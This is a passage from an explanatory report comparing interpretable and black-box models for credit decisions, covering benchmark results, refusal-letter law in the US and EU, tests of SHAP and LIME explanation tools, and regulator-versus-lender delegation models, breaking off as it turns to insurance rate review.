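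That single rule refuses anyone whose "external risk estimate" is below 72. The estimate is something like a credit score, computed elsewhere by a formula the reader cannot see. Duke's model uses it too, so both models are transparent except for this input, and neither would reveal a fault in it. The data are also a poor guide to what an error costs in practice, since about half of these borrowers defaulted, a far larger share than in an ordinary loan book.

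### Larger comparisons

In January 2026, Billa and colleagues published the broadest recent test of interpretable methods, using 216 real datasets. They compared nine methods on 137 tasks of predicting a quantity and seven on 79 tasks of predicting one of two classes, with four methods appearing in both groups. Explainable boosting machines ranked first at predicting quantities, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, additive models built from small neural networks, and a version of LASSO that includes squares and products of the variables. Ordinary linear models, greedy trees and a method that copies the most similar past cases did worse. The top three mostly kept their rankings when the researchers tested them on a range of outcomes missing from the training data, while trees fell in the rankings.

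For yes-or-no outcomes, which include most credit decisions, the transparent models had no stable ranking. Explainable boosting machines had a slight edge and naive Bayes, a simple probability method, did badly, but the other models' results overlapped, and no property of a dataset reliably indicated which model would predict best. A lender can therefore often try several types and choose the one its staff find easiest to read. The study included no black boxes, so it doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, a lender loses by choosing a transparent model.

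Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) did include them in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 published datasets, kept the 51 that met their standards, and ran 16 kinds of model on them, tuning most of the models heavily. They ranked the models by Elo rating, as in chess. The explainable boosting machine scored 1292, above random forests at 1201 but well below the best boosted trees (sums of many trees, each correcting the ones before) at 1532 and the leading neural network at 1569. The 277-point gap between the explainable boosting machine and the top network implies that it would beat the network on about one dataset in six.

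But a rating counts wins, however narrow. These are the AUC scores behind a few of them:

| Task | Explainable boosting machine | Best model | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO's home-equity loans | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.786 |
| Serious missed payments | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.841 |
| Credit-card default | 0.784 | 0.788 | 0.745 |
| Accepting a coupon while driving | 0.807 | 0.852 | 0.735 |

On the three credit tasks, the additive model predicts almost as well as the best model, while the plainer logistic regression does worse. The additive model is clearly less accurate on the coupon task and on several tasks of predicting a quantity. Compared with the best model, its typical error was about 20 percent larger for diamond prices, 27 percent for Miami house prices and 80 percent for the noise of an aircraft wing section. These quantities probably depend on three or more variables acting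 together, which the model's single-variable curves and pairwise terms cannot express. The gap isn't large for every quantity, and for health-insurance expenses it was 0.2 percent.

The comparison slightly favored the explainable boosting machine, because the researchers did not stop its training at the one-hour limit. Newer competitors have also appeared. The best score on FICO's data came from a tabular foundation model, a network trained in advance on many tables that can predict from a new one without further training. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists several newer models of this kind in the same benchmark.

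These results suggest that it would take little work to follow Rudin's weaker proposal, that anyone introducing a black box should report how well interpretable methods do. With default settings, the explainable boosting machine scored 0.799 on FICO's data, and across the benchmark it typically trained in about five seconds per thousand cases. A bank that hasn't made this comparison can't claim to know that it needs a black box.

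### The Rashomon argument

Why should a simple model come so close? Rudin's explanation starts from a name that the statistician Leo Breiman took from *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model h whose error L(h) is nearly as low as that of the best model h*:

L(h) ≤ (1 + ε) × L(h*)

where ε is the extra error that someone is prepared to tolerate. Take the 25.25 percent error of the best neural network in the study by Davis and colleagues as L(h*). With ε = 0.05 the limit is 26.5 percent, which lets in Duke's model and the random forest. With ε = 0.10 the shallow tree gets in as well, though barely. The single rule needs 0.16.

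Rudin argues that when this set is large, it probably contains a model that people can read. This does not strictly follow, since a large set could consist entirely of complicated models. The argument becomes convincing when we can explain why the set is large, and for credit there are two good reasons. First, whether someone falls behind on a loan depends on later events, such as illness or losing a job, that no credit file records. A complicated model can draw finer distinctions between applicants, but most of those distinctions matter much less than luck. Second, the variables are already informative. "Share of accounts never late" summarizes years of payments in a number that bears directly on the question, which leaves little for a network to work out.

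The wing-section data are close to the opposite case. The measurements come from controlled wind-tunnel tests and follow physical laws, so random variation masks less of the difference between models, and a model that captures the interactions predicts better.

The second reason doesn't hold for images and text. A pixel in the top left corner may be part of an ear in one photograph and part of a hedge in the next, so no curve for that pixel can be very useful. The model has to construct its own variables (edges, then shapes, then ears), which people find hard to read. Noise alone isn't enough to make simple models predict as well as complex ones. The next word in a sentence is often very uncertain, yet simple tables of word frequencies predict it far worse than large networks do. A readable model of images or text might still be possible if someone could first supply meaningful variables,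 but so far language models with built-in transparency have tended to perform worse than those without it.

Even where the argument holds, it shows only that a good simple model exists. Finding it can take a long search, as it does with optimal trees. Two models in the set with the same overall accuracy can also make different predictions for Ana, and one may rely on a shortcut that the other avoids. These differences are partly useful to an overseer, because she can insist on a model whose curves make sense when several predict equally well.

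### Rules for some people, a black box for the rest

Hybrid models are a compromise for cases where simple rules predict well for many people but not for everyone. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, give an example trained on the COMPAS data from Florida. It predicts no new offence for defendants aged 30 or over with three or fewer prior crimes, and a new offence for those aged 24 to 30 with more than five prior crimes. It uses a random forest for everyone else. Some methods train the black box first and then look for rules that can make some of its predictions, while others find the rules first.

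The developer can choose roughly what share of people the rules handle, but this doesn't determine which people they handle. The researchers trained thousands of hybrids with four methods on the COMPAS data and two US census datasets, kept those with nearly the best accuracy, and compared how often each group got a readable decision. The gap between groups was often large. In a few cases it was close to 100 percentage points, so the rules handled almost everyone in one group and almost no one in another. In the COMPAS results they examined most closely, African-American defendants generally got readable decisions less often than other defendants. The gaps were usually widest when the rules decided between a quarter and three quarters of all cases.

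A validator can check the rules line by line, but she can't do this for people the rules don't cover. If a typing error or a shortcut mainly affects those people, she has to rely on outcome audits and post hoc explanation to catch it. She couldn't see this problem from an average transparency figure of, say, 60 percent.

The gap between groups seems fairly easy to close. Jabbar Zare and colleagues changed two of the methods to reject any set of rules that left a gap of more than 5 percentage points in the training data. This substantially reduced gaps on new data, with little change in accuracy or the number of rules, and often reduced differences between groups in the predictions too. But it hardly changed how often the same defendant would get a readable rule from one hybrid and the random forest from another of nearly equal accuracy.

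## What did credit lenders learn from having to give reasons?

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before any of them used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, requires this whether the lender uses a scorecard, a hybrid or a black box. Lending therefore has a longer record than most fields of what happens when people affected by a model can demand an explanation.

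### What a refusal letter has to say

A lender that turns down an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, it isn't enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, say such disclosures aim to prevent discrimination, let people correct errors in their credit reports, and teach them to manage their finances.

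The lender has to disclose the reasons but not the formula. Regulators discourage giving more than four reasons, and they leave the lender some choice in how to pick them. It may compare the applicant with the average applicant or with people who scored at or just above the passing mark, among other methods. The choice matters even for a scorecard. Suppose these are the average points at Ana's first lender:

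| Variable | Ana | All applicants | Applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| Share of card limit in use | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Age of oldest account | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 40 | 65 | 60 |

Compared with all applicants, Ana loses 20 points on card use and 10 on missed payments, so card use is the main reason. Compared with people who just passed, she loses 10 on card use and 15 on missed payments, so missed payments matter more. Her letter would mention both in either case. But with a scorecard of ten variables, the comparison group could determine which four reasons the letter lists, even if the whole formula is public.

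To explain a black-box model's decision, a lender uses a method such as SHAP to rank the variables by influence, then translates the top ones into standard phrases called reason codes, such as "Length of employment". Lenders often group several variables under one code for simple models too, but grouping can lose more detail when a model has hundreds of variables. Some reasons come from outside the model, for example when a lender refuses everyone with a bankruptcy on file.

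### US law in 2026

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, told lenders that they could not use a model too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons. Blattner and Spiess note that the Bureau also reminded lenders to "validate the accuracy" of explanation methods that only approximate a model, but did not specify how. The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025. The statute did not change, so lenders must still give applicants reasons, but they have less official guidance on what counts as accurate for a black box.

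In April 2026 the Bureau amended Regulation B. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) describes three main changes, none of which concerns the reasons in refusal letters. The Bureau now holds that the Act does not authorise claims of disparate impact, and it has narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programs at for-profit lenders. A separate rule changed the requirements for data on small-business lending (KPMG, 2026).

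Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group, and either serves no legitimate business need or could be replaced by a less harmful practice that meets the need equally well. Four organisations challenged the Bureau's new position in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, so it took effect on 21 July 2026. Written arguments are scheduled until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Disparate-impact claims about mortgages are still possible under a different law, the Fair Housing Act.

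Applicants who are refused credit therefore still have a right to reasons, but lenders have lost one of their main legal motives for auditing outcomes across racial groups. The test results below suggest that these audits may be more useful than giving reasons for finding and reducing disparities.

### What banks owe their own validators

A refusal letter explains only one decision, so it does little to help a bank's model validators. They work under separate guidance, which from 2011 was SR 11-7. It called for developers to show that their data suited the model and were consistent with the theory behind it.

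In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, non-binding guidance that accepts interpretability measures as one form of evidence. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, the agencies also plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI, which SR 26-2 does not cover.

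With the same bulletin, the OCC rescinded its 1997 guidance for examiners of credit-scoring models. Blattner and Spiess cite that guidance for the practice of checking whether a variable has an "understandable relationship" to an applicant's creditworthiness as well as a statistical one. That check was probably the closest US bank supervisors came to asking for readable models, though a black box with sensible inputs might also have passed it.

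### Europe's right to an explanation

In the European Union, an applicant's right to an explanation comes mainly from data-protection law. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that law in February 2025 in a case against the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated check of her creditworthiness. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

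The ruling doesn't favour readable models as such. A lender could comply using a black-box model if it told Ana that correcting one missed payment would get her the loan, and could fail to comply even if it published every number in a 400-variable formula. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision. Its design requirements for credit-scoring systems are postponed until December 2027.

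### Testing the tools that lenders buy

These rules don't guarantee that the reasons a lender gets from a black-box model are true. Blattner and Spiess, then both at Stanford, tested whether such reasons are true with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre. JPMorgan Chase was among the project's funders. The researchers obtained records from one of the three national credit bureaus on just over 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012. The models were meant to predict which applicants would default on any card within two years.

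| Model | Variables | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Boosted trees | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

Logistic regression trails the best model by about 5 points, a wider gap than on FICO's home-equity data. But this is a plain logistic regression with automatically selected variables, and better transparent models exist. One participating company built a 20-variable model using a method designed for greater interpretability. The published results are anonymous, but the weakest of the six company models scored 0.844, so this one must have come within 3 points of the best.

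The researchers compared explanation tools from seven companies that sell software to lenders, along with free versions of LIME, SHAP and similar methods, on simple and complex models. They did not set out to evaluate inherently interpretable models, so the study doesn't show whether additive curves would have served a lender better than a black box with SHAP.

For the test of refusal reasons, they drew 3,000 applicants to whom the boosted trees gave more than a 10 percent chance of default, and treated them as refused. Five companies and four free tools each named four variables behind every refusal. Nobody knows the true reasons in models this complex, so the researchers relied on two indirect checks:

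- **Look-alikes.** They found another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named variables. If the model would accept that person, something other than the four variables must have mattered.
- **Improvements.** They changed the four variables in the applicant's favour where possible and ran the model again. If the reasons were good, the predicted risk should fall.

| Source of the four variables | Look-alikes accepted, logistic regression | Look-alikes accepted, complex models | Applicants approved after improvements, logistic regression | Applicants approved after improvements, complex models |
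|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 9% | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| LIME | 18% | 28% | 16% | 3% |
| Random choice | 27% | 33% | 2% | 2% |

On logistic regression, every tool beat random choice in the look-alike test, and LIME was better than SHAP at finding variables worth improving. This makes sense because LIME approximates a model with a simple sum, and logistic regression is nearly a simple sum itself. On the complex models, the gap between SHAP and LIME in the look-alike test grew from 9 points to 24. The four variables LIME chose beat random ones in only 56 percent of the improvement tests, and changing them slightly raised the predicted risk on average.

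How a lender uses SHAP also matters. Two of the tools ranked variables by the size of their SHAP values, whether the variable helped or hurt the applicant, and the complex models accepted as many as 24 percent of these tools' look-alikes. Ranking this way could list one of an applicant's strengths as a reason for refusing her. A validator could catch this mistake by reading the software settings, without understanding the model.

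Even the good results are fairly modest. A tool passes if its four variables matter more than four random ones, which is a much lower standard than naming the four that matter most. The best tool's improvements got only 15 percent of applicants approved by a complex model. Some applicants were far from approval, and four variables out of 652 rarely account for much of a score, so the reasons can be faithful and still have low coverage. A tool can also do well on the look-alike test by naming variables that correlate with the real causes, because people who match on four variables tend to resemble each other in other ways.

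### Different reasons for the same refusal

When two SHAP tools each listed four variables to explain the same refusal by logistic regression, an average of 2.4 variables appeared on both lists. The average overlap fell to 1.3 for the complex models, and was only 0.3 for two LIME tools.

Blattner and Spiess think that much of this disagreement arises because many variables are similar. One tool may pick mortgage payments 30 days late and another may pick those 60 days late, but the applicant would read the same thing in both letters. When they sorted the variables into 14 kinds of information, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, agreement between SHAP tools on the complex models rose to 1.8 out of four. It reached 2.8 when they sorted by loan product, but with only four product groups, two lists are almost certain to overlap. Grouping seems to solve less of the problem than they suggest.

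Reasons also changed with the model. Only 30 percent of the variables identified by the better SHAP tools were the same for the boosted trees and the larger neural network. This need not be an error, since models in the same Rashomon set can reach similar accuracy using different variables. Two lenders could give Ana different but correct lists of reasons based on the same credit file.

### From reasons to advice

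The law does not require lenders to tell rejected applicants how to get approved next time, though many would want to know. The researchers asked the companies to find each applicant a realistic path to approval within a year, ideally with no more than four changes. Some tools searched by trial and error among the variables with high SHAP values. Others used software that searched for the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision.

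| Model | Average changes per applicant | Applicants approved | Changes beyond the range seen in a year of real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| Boosted trees | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The most successful tool for the larger neural network got 73 percent of applicants approved, but with an average of 538 changes each. For logistic regression, one tool got everyone approved with four changes, but more than half of those changes were outside the range that real borrowers had achieved in a year. For about a third of applicants, the changes that led to approval and the reasons for refusal shared no variables, so an applicant who acted on her refusal letter might work on the wrong things.

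Blattner and Spiess warn against taking this as an argument for simpler models. They argue that a model trained on correlations, whether simple or complex, cannot predict what will happen when a person changes her behaviour. For example, someone who pays off her credit cards with a personal loan improves one variable and worsens another. The warning is fair for advice in general, but if the lender's threshold doesn't change, the applicant still needs a passing score from the model, and eight changes are easier to explain to her than 62.

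### Removing a disparity without explaining it

Lenders have also used explanations to look for racial disparities. The researchers estimated applicants' race or ethnicity from names and locations, and set each model's approval threshold so that about 5 percent of approved applicants were expected to default. The models accepted Black and Hispanic applicants at 66 to 81 percent of the rate for non-Hispanic white applicants. The two complex models had smaller gaps than the two simple ones, which contradicts what some lenders report from their own, more carefully prepared models.

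Some tools were good at identifying the variables behind the gap. The researchers reweighted the data so that both groups had the same distribution of an identified variable, then measured how much the gap shrank. For the boosted trees, the ratio of acceptance rates rose by 12 points on average, compared with 4 points for a random variable. Tools that didn't account for how much the model relied on each variable beat random choice only 19 percent of the time.

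Two companies recommended the traditional remedy, which is to drop the variables identified as causes of the gap and retrain the model. With the boosted trees, the better recommendation reduced the gap but made the model much less accurate, and the worse one reduced accuracy without reducing the gap. This is probably because a model with 652 variables can infer most of the information in a dropped variable from related ones.

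Three other approaches searched automatically for a fairer model. The researchers' own version trained the model to minimise

prediction error + λ × gap between the groups' average scores

where λ is the weight on fairness. Each value of λ gives a different model, so the lender gets a menu to choose from. A second approach combined this with a separate model that looks for disparities during training. The third tried many combinations of variables and settings without using race, and left it to compliance staff to compare the results.

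At a 20 percent risk threshold, the original boosted trees approved about 56 percent of Black and Hispanic applicants and 78 percent of white applicants. The fairest models from the three searches raised the approval rate for Black and Hispanic applicants by 10, 11 and 20 points, and none lowered the rate for white applicants. They also approved more people who went on to default. Overall, raising the ratio between the two groups' approval rates by about 10 points lowered AUC by roughly 2.5 points. It is up to the lender and its regulators to decide whether that is a good trade.

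These searches needed a measurement of the gap, which an outcome audit provides, but did not depend on knowing why the original model produced it. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) also stresses that the most powerful methods did not have to start by explaining the model. The same approach could work for language models when overseers can measure the behaviour they want to reduce, although the study's figures come from tables of named variables and don't show how well it would work there. The approach can't help with a shortcut or an unintended aim that nobody has thought to measure.

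For validators, the companies also listed the ten variables that mattered most to each model overall. Of the 16 lists based on SHAP, 14 did better than both random variables and close correlates of the listed variables. Pairs of tools agreed on about seven of the ten variables for simple models but only two for complex ones. When the researchers supplied data from a different period and asked what had changed the models' behaviour, tools that used the new data did no better than the original lists. A validator might use such a list to decide where to look after an outcome audit shows that a model has deteriorated.

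### Have refusal letters exposed a faulty model?

There is no well-known case in which an odd reason in a refusal letter led someone to a fault in a lender's model. One of the best-known disputes about a credit algorithm began with outcomes instead, when several Apple Card customers complained in 2019 that women had received much lower credit limits than their husbands. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

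Letters that give reasons are probably best at exposing errors in one person's data, such as a payment wrongly recorded as missed. If the applicant complains, the lender or credit bureau can correct her file, but the lender does not have to publish the correction, so there is little public evidence of these successes.

A shortcut would be harder to spot. It might produce the same strange reason in thousands of letters, but each applicant sees only her own, so the lender would have to look through all of them. The standard phrases could also hide it. Many of the 652 variables in the study were flags for missing or unusual entries. If a model relied on such a flag because of how one lender kept its records, the reason given in the letter might just be a short credit history.

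The duty to give reasons may have done more good before lenders deployed models. Blattner and Spiess report that many lenders held back from machine learning, or used it in limited forms, because they were unsure whether they could explain it well enough to comply. Some lenders may also insist on a monotonic model because its behaviour is easier to describe. Nobody can count the failures lenders avoided this way, or the good loans they failed to make because they kept a weaker model.

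## When should an overseer require simple models instead of auditing complex ones?

Whether a regulator should welcome lenders' caution about machine learning depends on how well she could control a complex model. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) treats this as a delegation problem. In economics, delegation means letting a better-equipped party choose, but limiting its options because its aims differ from yours.

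In their model, a lender builds a credit score and wants it to predict as accurately as possible. A regulator also cares about something else, such as the gap between racial groups or losses in a recession. She cannot take in all of a complex model, but she can get a short summary of it in the form of a linear regression of its scores on a few variables. This is a post hoc explanation of the model's average behaviour rather than of one decision.

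The overseer can ban complex models, which leaves the lender with a formula she can read and control in full, or she can allow any model whose summary shows the values she requires. Blattner and colleagues prove that if she allows complex models, the lender will meet her requirements in the summary and choose whatever suits it for everything the summary leaves out.

The ban is better for the regulator only when her own ideal model is easier to describe simply than the gap between her ideal and the lender's. In symbols, allowing complex models wins when

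min E[(L − R − s)²] < min E[(R − t)²]

where L and R are the scores that the lender and the regulator would each like an applicant to get, s is any weighted sum of the variables in the explanation, and t is any weighted sum of the variables in the simple model. The left side is the disagreement that remains after the regulator has corrected what she can see. The right side is the part of her own ideal that a simple model cannot express.

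### An example with numbers

Suppose a score depends on independent features a, b, c and so on, each with mean zero and variance one. The regulator's ideal score is 3a + 4b. A simple model or an explanation may use only one feature. The regulator's loss is the average squared difference between the score in use and the ideal score, which here equals the sum of the squared errors in the weights.

| Lender's ideal score | Loss under a ban (the model keeps b) | Loss with an explanation on b | Loss with an explanation on c |
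|---|---|---|---|
| 3a + 4b + 2c | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| 3a + 4b + 5c | 9 | 25 | 0 |
| 3a + 4b + 3c + 3d + 3e | 9 | 27 | 18 |

The ban always results in a loss of 9 because the simple model has to drop 3a. An explanation of b doesn't help here because the two sides already agree about b. In the first row, this explanation still results in a smaller loss than the ban, but only because the disagreement is small. An explanation of c removes the disagreement completely.

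In the second row, the ban beats an explanation of b, but a regulator would have to choose badly to get that explanation. The weight on c is now the largest in the lender's model, so even a tool that reports only the most important feature would identify c. In the third row, the ban beats any single explanation because the disagreement is spread over more features than one explanation can cover. A follow-up paper, *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024), concludes that targeted explanations generally work unless the misalignment is "very severe and high-dimensional".

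Real variables are correlated, so explanations are more powerful than the table suggests. If b and c had a correlation of 0.8, a regulator who could see only b could require a lower weight on it to offset the lender's use of c. This would cut her loss in the first row from 4 to 1.44.

### Two kinds of disagreement

The condition applies when the two sides want different scores for the same person. It need not apply when they only care about different people. For example, a vendor might train a diagnostic model on its own sample of patients, while the hospital that buys it cares about the patients in its wards. If patients with the same records face the same risk in both places, the best prediction for each patient is the same for both sides, so they have nothing to disagree about when the model is flexible.

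A ban can create a disagreement between the vendor and the hospital. If the hospital makes the vendor leave out diagnosed heart conditions and use only blood pressure, the weight on blood pressure has to account for both. The right weight then depends on how often high blood pressure and heart conditions occur together, which may differ between the vendor's patients and the hospital's. This argument holds only with plenty of data and a sample that includes every kind of patient the hospital treats. It also fails for shortcuts such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, because the tag does not predict the same risk everywhere.

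A regulator who wants a smaller average racial gap disagrees with the lender about scores. In effect, she wants to raise each applicant's score according to how likely someone with that credit file is to belong to a minority. The most useful explanation of the model for her therefore uses the variables that best predict group membership, even if other variables better predict default. Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted explanation, as opposed to a general one that summarises as much of the model as possible. If the explanation could include race itself, she would only need to set the average score for each group and could leave the rest to the lender, which would amount to an outcome audit before the model was in use.

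### The test on credit records

To test the theory, the researchers used the credit files of about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. Their imaginary lender trained boosted trees on more than 200,000 of these borrowers, using 518 variables, and approved anyone with at least an 85 percent predicted chance of repaying over two years. As in the FinRegLab study, they had to estimate race and ethnicity. The explanations and the simple models, which were linear regressions, each had five variables.

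| Model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average scores (points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no rule | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender sets the weights | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator sets the weights | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

The paper's results show that a very simple model reduces the approval gap *to* 1.0 point, not *by* only 1.0 point as the introduction says. This removes more than three quarters of the gap, almost as much as the general explanation does. The simple model does slightly better than either explanation on average scores. Banning complex models is not enough to achieve this, because the approval gap is 1.8 points if the lender picks the five weights.

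The case against the simple model therefore rests mainly on accuracy. Predicting the average risk for everyone would give an error of about 0.130. The unregulated trees reduce that error by 0.036. The model with a targeted explanation keeps about three quarters of this improvement, and the regulator's simple model keeps a little over two fifths. Blattner and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy under the explanation rules as small, which understates the loss of about a quarter of the improvement, but the simple model clearly loses more.

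The two explanations share two of their five variables. The general one adds records of late payment, and the regulator's main demand is to cut the weight on the share of accounts ever overdue from 0.26 to 0.14. The targeted one adds the average card limit and whether the borrower has recently been paying off the full balance. Both variables lower the predicted risk in the lender's own model, but the regulator requires them to count for almost nothing on average, presumably because they partly reflect who had access to credit in the past.

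Complying is easy in principle. The researchers took the lender's finished score, subtracted its regression on the five variables and added the regulator's version, without retraining the trees.

In a second test, the regulator worried about a recession. The researchers added 50,000 people whose recent card applications had been refused, and assumed that all of them would default in a bad economy and none in a good one. The regulator cared only about errors in the bad economy, while the lender gave those errors a weight of 20 percent. With no rule, the complex model's error in the bad economy was 0.178, slightly higher than the 0.175 of the regulator's preferred simple model. So a regulator who allows complex models without auditing them can do worse than one who bans them.

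Either explanation reduced the error to about 0.156. Targeting the explanation made little difference this time, because the variables that identify people at risk in a recession are much like the ones that predict default in general. Lending also changed only modestly. In the bad economy, the unregulated model approved 65 percent of the people who would later default, compared with 63 percent under the targeted explanation and 68 percent under the simple model.

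### How simple is simple?

Rudin would object that a five-variable linear regression is a weak example of a readable model, and the paper's own comparison of methods supports her. A linear model with all 518 variables reached an AUC of 0.860 on these data, against 0.867 for the boosted trees. The five-variable limit, rather than the linear form, must therefore account for most of the accuracy the simple model lost.

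A regression on a single variable, a commercial credit score, had a prediction error of 0.1031, lower than both five-variable models and equal to the complex model with a targeted explanation. The score's formula may be secret, so this regression isn't a transparent alternative, but it shows how much predictive information a well-made summary of a credit file can contain.

A model with 518 weights is also too large for anyone to hold in mind. The relevant competitors lie in between, such as the explainable boosting machines and grouped scorecards that came close to the best models on other credit data. Blattner and colleagues repeated their test with ten and twenty variables and report that complex models with explanations still did better. But the simple models were again linear regressions on automatically selected variables, without learned curves or expert revision.

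The theorem is compatible with Rudin's rule. If the simple model in the example uses two features instead of one, it can match the regulator's ideal of 3a + 4b exactly. She then loses nothing by banning complex models, and an audit can at best do equally well. Blattner and colleagues accept that a ban can be right when simple models perform nearly as well as complex ones, but they disagree with Rudin about how often that happens. For tabular credit data, the evidence is closer to Rudin's view than the experiment by Blattner and colleagues suggests.

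### What the regulator has to know

The targeted explanation works so well partly because the researchers told the regulator what the disagreement was about. A real overseer may only suspect that something is wrong. Suppose the lender's ideal score is 3a + 4b plus 5 times a third feature, and the regulator knows only that this feature is c, d or e. If she asks for an explanation about c, she has a one in three chance of removing the problem and a two in three chance of losing 25, so her expected loss is about 16.7. The ban still loses 9, and she doesn't need to know which feature it is. If the third feature's weight is 2 instead of 5, the audit's expected loss is only about 2.7, and she should allow the complex model. The two options have the same expected loss at a weight of about 3.7.

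This gives simple models an advantage against failures nobody has thought of, provided those failures could be large. Shortcuts, such as relying on a hospital tag, are often failures of this kind. A model limited to a few sensible variables cannot use the tag. With a complex model, no one designs an explanation to test for the tag before suspecting that the model uses it, and a general explanation will include the tag only if it has a large effect on average.

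The regulator also has to know which values to demand. In the experiment, the researchers got these values from a second complex model, which they trained on the lender's data to satisfy the regulator's preferences. A real agency would need similar data and skills, or a rougher way to set the values.

The explanation is more trustworthy than most, because anyone with access to the lender's scores can run the regression, and the averages it reports are exact. The tools that FinRegLab tested had to explain individual refusals, which is harder. But the regulator must run the regression on the model that the lender uses and on a fair sample of applicants. The theory also assumes that the lender wants only accuracy. A lender trying to evade the rule could give a card limit the required weight on average while penalising a low limit in some neighbourhoods and rewarding it in others.

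Comparing the two sides of the inequality still makes sense for language models, but both sides are harder to work out. An overseer has no short list of named variables on which to regress a chatbot's answers. No simple model could replace a chatbot, so a ban on complex models would in practice ban chatbots. An unintended aim is also a kind of disagreement that an overseer would struggle to name in advance.

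### Paying for the inspection

Blattner and colleagues treat the explanation as free. Gillis and colleagues add a cost of inspection, c, and let the regulator choose when to inspect. In their example, a lender chooses between a risky rule and a conservative one. A quarter of the time, the training data show that a bad economy is certain. Otherwise the chance of a good economy is two in three. The lender always prefers the risky rule, and the regulator does too unless the data show that a bad economy is certain.

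| Regulation | Value to the regulator | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the risky rule | 2 | 2.5 |
| Heavy penalty for any bad outcome | 2 | 2.5 |
| Inspection before every deployment | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Inspection only after a bad outcome | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

The heavy penalty does no better than the ban because it punishes bad luck as well as bad judgement, so the lender avoids the risky rule even when it is reasonable. An inspector who looks at the model and its training data can tell bad luck from bad judgement. If c is 1, inspecting every model gives the regulator 1.75, less than she gets by doing nothing. Inspecting only after a bad outcome gives her 2.5, because she inspects just a quarter of the time and the threat of inspection is enough to make the lender heed the warning.

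A regulator without the resources for even that may still prefer to limit the model's inputs or form, which is easy to check. Gillis and colleagues also describe a less demanding inspection, a stress test that runs the finished model on a chosen set of applicants. It suits a regulator who finds it easier to say how the model should treat particular people than how much weight it should give each variable. They recommend enforcing the rules before deployment when later penalties would be too weak to deter the lender.

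## What did insurance regulators gain by reading the models?

US states regulate the price of car and home insurance, and many inspect an insurer's pricing model before anyone pays a premium based on it. Under prior-approval laws, an insurer can't use a new rate until the state accepts it. Under file-and-use laws, it can charge the rate as soon as it has filed the documents, and under use-and-file laws, it can file them after it starts charging the rate. Some states require approval only for large changes, and some markets need no filing at all. State laws usually require that rates not be excessive, inadequate (too low to cover claims) or unfairly discriminatory. Traditionally, a rate is unfairly discriminatory if people with similar expected costs pay different prices.

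### One premium, three multipliers

Insurers used to calculate each rating factor separately. If young drivers have more accidents and also tend to own older cars, an insurer using separate averages charges a young driver with an old car twice for part of the same risk. A generalised linear model (GLM) avoids this by estimating all the factors together. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators, writes guidance for them but has no regulatory power. According to the NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020), most car and home rating plans by then used GLMs, which are "relatively transparent" compared with other complex models.

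A pricing GLM usually adds up effects on the logarithm of expected cost:

log(expected cost) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying, so the insurer can publish the model as a base rate and a list of multipliers. Suppose the base rate is $600 a year. Ana has one at-fault claim (1.25), drives few miles (0.80), and has a low credit-based insurance score (1.20), a number that insurers calculate from credit records to predict claims. Her premium is

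$600 × 1.25 × 0.80 × 1.20 = $720

If the claim on a driver's record belongs to someone else, correcting the record lowers her premium to $576. A reviewer can see that a low credit score raises any driver's premium by 20 percent, and can ask the insurer to justify that figure.

### What reviewers ask for

The NAIC's guidance for GLMs includes a long list of suggested questions, grouped into levels by importance. A reviewer needs level 1 information to begin and asks for level 4 information only when she has serious concerns. States can use as much of the list as they like.

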